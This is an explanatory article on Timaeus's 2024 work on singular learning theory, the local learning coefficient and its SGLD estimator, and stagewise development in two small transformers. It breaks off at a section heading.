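# Timaeus's developmental interpretability and learning-coefficient work in early 2024

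## Timaeus, singular learning theory and the posts of early 2024

Timaeus is an AI safety research organisation that uses singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how neural networks acquire their abilities during training. In February and March 2024, Timaeus and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne published two papers and several forum posts on this subject. They argued that networks learn in distinct stages, and that a quantity from SLT, the local learning coefficient, can detect stages that do not show up in a network's overall error. Their larger aim was alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

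### The group and its agenda

Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) launched Timaeus on 22 October 2023 with a post, *Announcing Timaeus*. Hoogland became executive director and van Wingerden ran operations and finances; both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from Amsterdam. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy. The research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at Melbourne whose group did much of the early work. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the announcement lists Murfet as research director, though he did not leave academia for the job until early 2025. Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant and had a team of six by the end of February 2024.

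The developmental interpretability agenda predates Timaeus. In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that researchers might understand a network by watching its circuits form during training (a circuit is a group of weights that together do one job). Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into readable parts, usually starts from a network that has finished training. Hoogland and colleagues took their approach from embryology, where biologists understand an adult organism partly by following the key steps in its development from the embryo. They were most interested in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes from one kind of internal organisation to another. Other researchers had already reported such changes in language models and in the chess program AlphaZero.

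The July post listed several ways the plan could fail. Only a small fraction of a network's important structure might form in transitions, with the rest accumulating gradually. Transitions might be too frequent to sort, or each might involve most of the network, so that studying them individually would save no work over studying the whole network at once. Or the pieces might form separately and never add up to an account of the finished model. The plan therefore began with six months of sanity checks on known examples.

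### Regular and singular models

A neural network has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the data. The loss forms a landscape over all possible parameter settings, with the height at each point equal to the loss there. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, moves a single point downhill in this landscape, using a small random batch of data for each step. The population loss is the loss averaged over the true source of the data instead of a finite sample.

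The loss landscape is degenerate in many places, meaning the parameters can move in some direction with little or no change in the loss. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input first by a and then by b, only the product matters. Setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same function as a = 1 and b = 6, so the best settings form a curve instead of a point. Large networks are degenerate in many ways. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the case of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any values.

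Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting, like a bowl. Linear regression is the standard example. Models that break either condition, including neural networks, are singular. Classical large-sample statistics assumes a bowl-shaped loss. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, used algebraic geometry to develop a theory that doesn't need this assumption, and published the first main results in a 2009 book. Carroll (2023) introduced the theory to alignment researchers in *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, but warned that although the core theorems have rigorous proofs, what they imply about modern deep learning "is still speculative".

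Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings, whereas SGD keeps only one. The distribution starts as a prior. After n data points it becomes the posterior, in which the weight of a setting w is proportional to its prior weight times exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those points. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows steadily into a Gaussian bump around the best setting, but the posterior of a singular model can stay concentrated in one part of parameter space for a long time and then move to another.

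### The free energy formula

To say when the posterior moves, the theory assigns each region of parameter space a free energy, the negative logarithm of the region's total Bayesian weight. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Watanabe's formula gives its approximate value for large n:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss per sample in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity and is lower where the landscape is more degenerate. The full theorem has further terms that grow more slowly than log n, and people who apply it usually treat them as constant.

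The regular case shows where the log n comes from. After n samples, the posterior of a model with d parameters fills a ball of radius about 1/√n. The ball's volume is of order n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. So λ = d/2, and each parameter adds the same penalty, (1/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion uses this penalty, and statisticians have long used it to choose between models. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, a post in Carroll's series, applies the criterion to 61 noisy points from a quadratic curve. A straight line scores 63.09, a quadratic 62.80 and a cubic 64.83, where lower is better. The cubic fits very slightly better than the quadratic, but the improvement is smaller than the penalty for the extra parameter.

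In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often well below it. It also differs between regions of parameter space, so regions of a single network can be compared much as a statistician compares a line with a cubic. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n, so among equally accurate solutions, the more degenerate ones, with lower λ, generalise better.

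Suppose a network's parameter space contains two regions, A and B. The best setting in A has λ = 5, while the best setting in B has λ = 15 but a loss 0.01 lower per sample. With n samples, B's better fit lowers its free energy relative to A by 0.01n, and its added complexity raises it by 10 ln n. At 1,000 samples the gain is 10 and the penalty about 69, so nearly all of the posterior lies in A. The two balance at about 9,100 samples, after which B has the lower free energy. The change is abrupt because Bayesian weight depends exponentially on free energy. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are about 100 to 1 for A at 8,600 samples and about 74 to 1 for B at 9,600.

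This is a Bayesian phase transition. As in the example, it typically goes from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one. It does not by itself describe training, because the n in the formula counts data points, not training steps, and SGD moves a single point through the landscape. In the July 2023 post, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that phase transitions over training have "an unclear scientific status" and conjectured that most of them are phase transitions in the sense of SLT.

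When Timaeus announced itself on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, a commenter objected that a sudden drop in the loss curve does not establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Many networks show such drops, and they can have other causes. Timaeus replied by distinguishing Bayesian transitions from "dynamical" ones, in which a training run lingers near one critical point of the loss (a place where the landscape is level) and then moves to another. The group acknowledged that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy size, but was reasonably confident that they exist. In September 2026, Levine still called it a central open question whether the geometry in singular learning theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

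### The toy model of superposition

The group did have one case in which it could check both kinds of transition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. In the main version, the network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all six. Only one input is active at a time. Each input has a direction in the plane, so one can draw the weights as six arrows.

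Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the pentagon, five arrows spread out evenly and the network in effect gives up on the sixth input; the hexagon represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, the hexagon a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The difference of 1.5 has a simple explanation. The sixth arrow fixes two parameters that were free before, its bias fixes one more, and each costs a half. (A regular model with the same 18 parameters would have λ = 9.)

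The exact values let them test the free energy formula, which predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples. They sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. The agreement is good for a formula that strictly holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity. However, their method of sorting posterior samples into polygons became unreliable for datasets below 400 samples, and they advised against drawing strong conclusions from the match.

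They then trained the network with SGD. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values predicted for the polygons, and the estimated λ jumped up at each drop, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". They used this to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that behind each dynamical transition in training is a Bayesian transition between the same two configurations.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the formula. The switch from pentagon to hexagon, the Bayesian transition they had confirmed best, never appeared in their training runs. They suggested it may just be improbable at any given step. For two of the transitions that did appear, they could not determine whether a Bayesian counterpart exists. The runs also started near a square arrangement of arrows or from posterior samples, not from the random weights usual in practice. At the most degenerate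 points, the estimates of λ were negative, and only their ordering was correct. The experiment does establish that the same critical points organise Bayesian learning and SGD in this one network.

### February and March 2024

The question in early 2024 was whether anything similar held in networks that do something useful. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, submitted on 4 February, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient through the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One had 3 million parameters and modelled text, and the other had about 50,000 and solved linear regression problems from examples in its input. Also in February, Furman and Lau (2024) dealt with measuring the coefficient in larger networks in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*.

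On 28 February, Timaeus published a progress report, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, which named two main uncertainties behind its research. The first was whether the central quantities of SLT could be estimated at sufficient scale, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models such as language models. The second was how common phase transitions are in training and whether one can detect them, a doubt that the October announcement had called the strongest critique of the agenda. Timaeus wrote that the work of the past four months had "significantly reduced these uncertainties".

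The report cited accurate measurements of the learning coefficient in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, a result also reported in Lau and colleagues (2023), *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Deep linear networks have no nonlinearities, so they compute only a linear function however many layers they have. Researchers use them because they can check estimates against the correct value from theory. The evidence for language models went up to only 3 million parameters, so the claim about realistic models rested on much smaller networks than the 100 million figure suggests.

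Timaeus reported "hidden" phase transitions in both transformers. These were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast in terms of training steps, so the group began to call them developmental stages. It expected enough structure to form this way to make the approach viable, but not all of it. This finding is more modest than the one hoped for in the July 2023 agenda, since slow stages lack the abruptness that was supposed to make transitions easy to spot.

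Two posts followed in March. On 11 March Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, argued against reading λ as a measure of description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down. Murfet's example is a computer program whose code the machine sometimes misreads. Each bit the program uses adds at most one half to λ, and a bit the machine can misread without spoiling the output adds less. The posterior can therefore favour a program that tolerates errors over an equally long and accurate one that doesn't. Murfet added that nobody knew whether neural network training has the same bias.

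On 20 March, Hoogland (2024) presented the transformer results to the Forum in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, writing that the existence of stages in more realistic models "validates a major prediction of SLT" and, of the programme, "We now think this is actually going to work." The paper's 2025 version, accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, is more cautious, describing "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked. Neither progress post started a debate. The replies to the February report are congratulations, an exchange about reading lists and a note about a broken link, and the March post has a single comment, according to the Forum page of Carroll, a co-author of the paper.

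## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Timaeus based the stages it reported in early 2024 on estimates of the local learning coefficient, λ, in networks where nobody can calculate it exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* defines λ and provides the method for estimating it.

### Volume near a minimum

Take a parameter setting w* where the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it in parameter space. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose population loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. V(ε) shrinks as ε shrinks, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent that governs how fast:

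V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The full formula has an extra factor of (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. When m = 1, this factor disappears, and scaling the tolerance by a factor of a scales the volume by a^λ. λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when the tolerance halves.

Two loss functions with two parameters each show the difference this makes. The loss w1² + w2² is a bowl. The region where it is below ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w1²w2⁴ is zero along both axes, and the region where it is below ε is a cross whose arms get thinner as ε falls. In the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Halving ε then leaves 50% of the disc's area and about 84% of the cross's. Dividing ε by 10,000 leaves a ten-thousandth of the disc's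 area and about a tenth of the cross's.

### What parameter counts and curvature miss

A parameter count cannot distinguish these landscapes, since both have two parameters. λ also depends on the data distribution, which a parameter count does not reflect. Lau and colleagues computed the exact coefficient for randomly drawn deep linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that it decreased with depth, even though extra layers add parameters.

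Another common approach uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to measure how sharply the loss curves at the minimum. For a bowl in d dimensions, the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so gentler curvature means more volume. At a degenerate minimum, the determinant is zero and the formula does not apply. For w1²w2⁴, every second derivative at the origin is zero, as it is for a constant function, so the exponent 1/4 can't be determined from the Hessian.

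Curvature also depends on which weights one uses to express the same function, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In these networks, one can divide the weights and biases feeding a layer by ten and multiply the weights leaving it by ten without changing the output for any input. This rescaling changes the curvature but not the LLC, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches or squeezes small volumes only by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the exponent.

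The LLC still depends on the choice of model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model, w⁸f1 + (1 − w⁸)f2, that blends a simple function f1, such as the identity, with a complicated one f2, such as a random lookup table. The model produces f1 at w = 1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. It produces f2 at w = 0, where the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower LLC, and so counts as the less complex solution, because this model needs so little precision in w to implement it. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think the LLC of neural networks may depend less on the choice of model, but they have not shown that it does.

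### From volume to an estimate

The only known way to calculate λ exactly is resolution of singularities, a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. Measuring V(ε) directly in millions of dimensions is also impractical. The estimator instead samples parameter settings near w* and measures the average increase in loss.

To see why this works, suppose a sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβu), where u is the excess of its loss over the loss at w*, n is the number of data points and β is a constant called the inverse temperature. Since V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the volume of settings with excess loss close to u grows as u^(λ−1). Weighting that volume by exp(−nβu) and taking the average of u gives λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average by nβ therefore recovers λ, which gives the estimator:

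λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

With a million data points, nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the samples is 0.01 higher than the loss at w*, the estimate is 724.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of gradient descent with added noise. The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly changes the current setting w by

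Δw = (s/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

Here s is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch. The gradient term pushes w towards lower loss, and the term with γ, the localisation strength, pulls it back towards w*. The noise is Gaussian with variance s in each direction, and it keeps the sampler moving through the low-loss region instead of settling at the bottom. The program stores the batch loss at each step, discards the early steps, and averages the rest. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

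### Choosing the settings

The choice of temperature, β = 1/log n, comes from a theorem Watanabe proved in 2013. At this β, the posterior average of the total loss matches the free energy, nL + λ log n, in its leading terms. At β = 1, the total loss would rise by only about λ, which is of the same order as the chance fluctuations in a finite dataset. Lowering β to 1/log n lets the samples spread further and raises the increase to λ log n. For a million data points, β is about 0.07, so each data point has about 7% of its usual weight.

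The localisation strength γ keeps the sampling near w*. If γ is too small, the sampler can drift into a region with lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the pull toward w* overwhelms the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the loss landscape. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 when sampling goes wrong. The theory requires a ball with a hard boundary, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that a soft pull gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

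They found that the step size was the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not spread out enough before it stops, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the sampler diverge. They suggest computing how often a stricter sampler would accept the same steps, and tuning the step size until the average acceptance rate is between 0.90 and 0.95. The run must also be long enough for the loss to level off, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

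### Tests against known values

The first version of Lau and colleagues' paper, from August 2023, recovered the correct coefficient only in toy models with two parameters. It was unclear whether the method measured the LLC in a real network or only something related to it. Furman and Lau addressed this in February 2024 in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, and the later version of the original paper includes most of their experiments.

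They began by checking whether small batches distort the estimate. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which computes every gradient from the full dataset and rejects some steps to correct for numerical error. They tested both methods on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates on datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. This supports the use of small batches, but it does not show that either estimate was correct, because the network's true coefficient is unknown.

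Estimates can be checked against true values in deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients are given by Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula. The formula uses only the layer widths and the rank of the overall linear map (roughly, how many independent directions its output can take). Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the examples more realistic. The largest class had 54 networks with up to 40 hidden layers. For each of these, they ran 50,000 SGLD steps and averaged the last tenth. The estimates tracked Aoyagi's values across the whole range, including when w* came from gradient descent instead of the known solution. Some runs diverged and produced no estimate.

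Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all of a network's best solutions, but Furman and Lau measured the LLC at a randomly chosen solution. The true LLC there could be higher than the formula's value, so an estimate that matches the formula could in principle be too low. Furman and Lau expected the difference to be small.

They also followed small linear networks through training. From a suitable starting point, such a network learns one direction of the target at a time, so its rank rises in steps. They estimated the LLC after replacing the training targets with the network's own current outputs, which makes the current weights a true minimum. The estimated LLC rose at each step as the loss fell. This confirms that the LLC responds to a known change of structure, although the loss curve already shows these changes.

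They also tested rescaling in small ReLU networks. They varied the factor between two adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant to within statistical error. The plain sampler would have needed impractically small steps, so they had to adjust the step size separately for each layer, which they did by hand using the known factor. In a trained network nobody knows the right factors in advance, so the result does not guarantee that an ordinary SGLD run has the same invariance.

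### Networks without known values

The later version of *The Local Learning Coefficient* applies the estimator to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Lau and colleagues varied one training setting at a time, with five runs for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached a training loss near zero, so that loss could not have distinguished them. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the estimated LLC.

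No true LLC values are available for ResNet18, so the experiment supports only comparisons between networks measured in the same way. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of runs and removed the occasional negative or divergent estimate by hand. The association between low LLC and good generalisation does not show whether a low LLC explains good generalisation.

The estimates are also far below the parameter counts. A network with 1.9 million parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, had an LLC of about 1,000, whereas a regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 930,000. The value varied little over 80 training runs. It was lower when the network was trained with entropy-SGD, a method that directly seeks regions of low free energy. The theory predicts this result, although the estimator derives from almost the same quantity that entropy-SGD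 minimises.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Replacing full gradients with small batches removes the formal guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution, as Furman and Lau acknowledged. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) showed that the standard proofs that SGLD converges also don't apply to deep linear networks. Those proofs assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than linearly as the parameters grow. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails with two or more layers. Earlier results show that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges under such conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the sampler's success near a minimum as an open theoretical problem.

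They then compared five samplers on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, at points where they knew the exact LLC. Every sampler was correct on average at some step size, but a substantial fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those same step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients, was the most effective. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the correct order, which matters most for tracking changes over training.

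The errors also depended on where in the loss landscape the samplers ran. In small linear networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp variant overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland had no explanation for this. On a four-layer transformer, the RMSProp variant failed visibly when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without obvious warning.

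Even perfect agreement on linear networks would not show that the estimator is accurate on nonlinear ones. In a linear network, the LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions. In general, this value is only an upper limit on the LLC. For example, the best solutions of the landscape w1²w2⁴ form two crossing lines in a plane. One direction leads away from them, so the rule for linear networks gives 1/2, but the LLC at the crossing is 1/4. Linear networks therefore don't test the estimator on this kind of degeneracy, which nonlinear networks may have.

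*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) reports practical failures in estimating the coefficient for small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Tuning the sampler on one network gave a stable estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2. The same settings gave 157 ± 57 on a network with a different activation function, and the separate sampling runs disagreed. The estimate for a single block of the first network converged at 147 ± 2, which is higher than the estimate for the whole network. This is a reason not to read either number as an absolute measure of complexity. For a single dead unit, one whose incoming and outgoing weights have collapsed to zero, the estimate was negative and no setting fixed it.

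In another comparison, Shirodkar tuned the sampler separately for each of 18 training checkpoints and still had to drop seven of them because the estimates were negative or the runs disagreed. Shirodkar was proposing an alternative method that does not use sampling, and the networks were small and unusual. The results still fit the original papers' warnings that the sampler settings need retuning for each kind of model.

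### Scaling since 2024

In early 2024, researchers were using the LLC to interpret language models with about 3 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that it has since been used on language models with up to 100 million. In *Timaeus in 2024*, a review that Hoogland posted on 20 February 2025, Timaeus stated that its most important SLT-based methods now worked on models with billions of parameters, which had removed its main doubts about whether the approach was practical. That statement could cover methods other than the LLC, and running a sampler on a model of that size does not show that its estimates are accurate. The largest test of accuracy against exact values is still the one on linear networks with about 100 million parameters.

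## Stages in the training of two small transformers

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. They could not compare their estimates with the exact coefficients, which are unknown for these networks, so they checked the shape of the LLC curve. If the LLC tracks real changes inside a network, the points where the curve flattens should coincide with changes that other measurements can detect.

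### The two models

Both models acquire in-context learning, the ability to predict better as the input gets longer without any change to the weights. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that this ability appears suddenly during the training of language models, so it was a natural test case.

The 3-million-parameter language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of up to 1,024 tokens from part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It has two layers of attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, but no multilayer perceptrons, the other kind of layer that transformers normally have. Olsson's group had already studied models of this design, so Hoogland and colleagues knew which structures to look for.

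The regression model has about 50,000 parameters and includes multilayer perceptrons. Its input is a series of examples, each with a vector x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus noise. The weights differ between series, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the next y. The best possible predictions for this task are known from statistics.

### From the LLC curve to stages

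Hoogland and colleagues saved copies of each model during training and estimated the LLC of each copy. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, since changes slow as training goes on. A stage ends where the slope reaches zero. If the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never reach zero, so they also ended a stage where the slope's magnitude fell below a small threshold. They then compared each stage with separate measures of the model's behaviour and internal structure.

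The number of stages and the location of their boundaries depend partly on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold. A looser threshold gave several extra candidate boundaries in the regression model. Once these settings are fixed, a program finds the boundaries without further human judgment.

They also departed from the standard sampler settings. They set the temperature using the size of one sampling batch instead of the whole dataset, which lets the sampler range more widely than it would at the temperature derived from Watanabe's theorem. For the language model, they used a localisation strength of at least 100, while Lau's group had suggested 1 to 10. These choices made the estimates stable, but they are a reason to interpret only changes in the estimates within a run, not their absolute values.

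### The language model

The language model trained for 50,000 steps, which the LLC curve divided into five stages.

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
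| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

In LM1, the first stage, the model learned bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. These frequencies give the best possible predictions from the current token alone. The model's predictions were closest to the true bigram frequencies around step 900, when the stage ended, and moved away from them afterwards.

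In LM2, the language model learned common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the pieces "L", "in" and "ux" that make up "Linux". This requires information about the order of the tokens, which the model gets from a set of vectors that encode position. To test when the model began to use these vectors, Hoogland and colleagues set them to zero at different points in training. This did not affect the loss until about step 900, but increased it from then on.

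The induction circuit forms during LM3 and LM4. It consists of two types of attention head that together continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, the name "Dursley" might appear twice in a passage, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. When "D" appears for the second time, an induction head in the second layer uses these records to find the token that followed the first "D", which is "urs", and makes "urs" a more likely prediction.

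The team measured these heads on sequences of random tokens, where the model could not rely on familiar phrases. In LM3, two first-layer heads began to attend more to the preceding token. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated pattern, as the model's in-context learning improved.

The boundaries do not mark where each structure begins. The weights of the future induction heads started to align with those of the first-layer heads early in LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. The previous-token heads kept developing through LM4.

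These boundaries are not visible in the test loss, which fell smoothly with no clear plateaus. The stages also do not account for everything the model learned. LM5 takes up two thirds of the training run, and the loss fell almost as much during it as during LM4, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant corresponding change in structure or behaviour.

### The regression model

The regression model trained for ten times as long and also went through five stages.

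| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Collapse of layer-norm weights near the output |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Spread of the collapse to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

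The hidden weights average to zero over all the series, so a model that ignores the examples does best by always predicting zero. The regression model learned to do roughly this in LR1. LR1 resembles the language model's bigram stage, which also came before any use of the wider context. In LR2, the regression model learned to infer the weights from the examples, which accounts for most of the rise in its LLC.

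In LR3 and LR4, the LLC fell by 56.4, about a third of what it had gained. Predictions on typical inputs continued to improve slightly, but they got worse for inputs much larger than those in training. Layer normalisation rescales the signals that pass between parts of a network, with one adjustable weight for each dimension. During these stages, many of these weights dropped to zero. The model's predictions then depended on only a handful of dimensions, and many of its other parameters no longer affected the output. This makes the loss landscape more degenerate, which Hoogland and colleagues conjecture explains part of the LLC's fall.

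The claim that the LLC reveals stages hidden from the loss is only partly true for the regression model. Its loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, but not the later ones.

The theory also has difficulty explaining the falling LLC. In the standard examples of Bayesian phase transitions, a model becomes more complex as it becomes more accurate. The free energy formula favours a lower λ when the loss is equal, but it does so at every sample size, so its leading terms cannot explain why a model would first settle in the more complex state and only later leave it. In the 2025 version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

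### Essential dynamics

To support the stage boundaries, the 2024 paper used a second method, essential dynamics, which examines a model's outputs instead of its loss landscape. At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs as one very long list of numbers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which these lists vary most. The top three directions captured 78% of the variation in both models, and projecting the outputs onto them turned each training run into a curve in three dimensions.

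They looked for places where this curve turned as if orbiting a fixed point. They did this by drawing the best-fitting circle at each point of the curve and finding stretches where neighbouring circles nearly coincided. They also looked for sharp corners. When such features appeared at the same step in all three two-dimensional views of the curve, and their positions were consistent with a single point in three dimensions, they called that point a form. A form is a set of outputs, so one can examine what it would predict.

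The language model had two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4. The first mostly favours tokens that begin with a space, in effect predicting that the current word is over. The second gives extreme scores to repeated patterns of the kind that induction heads complete. This is some evidence that forms are meaningful, since the method uses no information about words or induction.

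The forms match the stage boundaries less closely in the regression model. The team offered the first three, at steps 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100, as evidence for boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. A fourth, at 168,900, falls in the middle of LR4, and the team took it as a sign of a possible substage.

Principal component analysis of a random walk in many dimensions produces smooth waves, and plotting these against each other gives looping curves with clear turning points. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treated such curves as the null hypothesis, wrote that a turning point alone is not evidence of an important event, and required the features to agree across all the views. They simulated a random walk in 10,000 dimensions and found that the models' components resembled its waves only in some stages. They also checked the restrictions that a form places on the components at the step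 where it occurs. Some held closely, with values such as 64 against a required 61, and others less so, such as −31 against −21.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but a network is usually not at one during training. A sampler started there might move downhill, which would make the estimate meaningless. In the first version, Hoogland and colleagues called it surprising that the procedure works and conceded that "our methodology goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations". They suggested that parts of the model may be at critical points for parts of the data, even when the whole model is not at a critical point for all of it. The 2025 version adds that earlier experiments had also obtained sensible estimates away from minima, and that a strong enough pull towards the starting point keeps the estimates stable. However,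 stability does not show that the estimates measure the LLC, because a strong pull would steady the sampler whatever the loss landscape looked like.

Some of the changes in the LLC are also small. The fall in LM3 is 1.57, about 3% of the rise over the previous two stages. In the regression model, repeating the estimate with different random numbers gave a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training, more than the rise of 3.56 in LR5. To reduce this noise, the team used the same sequence of random numbers at every checkpoint.

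Repeating the training runs is a better way to check whether the small changes are real. The first version had five runs of the regression model but only one of the language model. For the revision, Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model from five different starting points. They found LM1 to LM4 in every run, and LM5 split into further stages in three. The small fall in LM3 is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, though its cause is still unclear. All five regression runs showed the same five stages, with very little variation.

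The repeated runs confirm the shape of the LLC curve, but the interpretation of the stages is specific to the original runs. The team searched for changes that coincided with each stage, and in a network where many things change at once, a long enough search could find one in almost any interval. The stages are most convincing when a measure turns right at a boundary, as the bigram score and the use of position both do near step 900.

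Even a perfect match would not show that changes in degeneracy cause new structure to form. New structure could change the LLC as a side effect, or something else in training could cause both. Hoogland and colleagues leave the search for a causal link to future work.

### The 2025 revision

The revised paper has a new title and narrower claims, and its list of methods omits essential dynamics. The language-model part had already appeared, without the regression model, in a mid-2024 workshop paper by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. That paper's summary likewise mentions only the LLC.

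In the first version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues concluded that transformers develop in stages and conjectured that the overall course of training would remain simple even in much larger models. In the revision, they describe their results as two "case studies" and do not claim that other transformers develop the same way. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages in the LLC curve.

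The revised paper also compares the LLC with measures of curvature based on the Hessian. In the regression model, curvature and the LLC rose together at first, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. The curvature measures are simpler and more familiar, but they did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did, which supports using the LLC, at least in this model.

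### Measuring parts of the model

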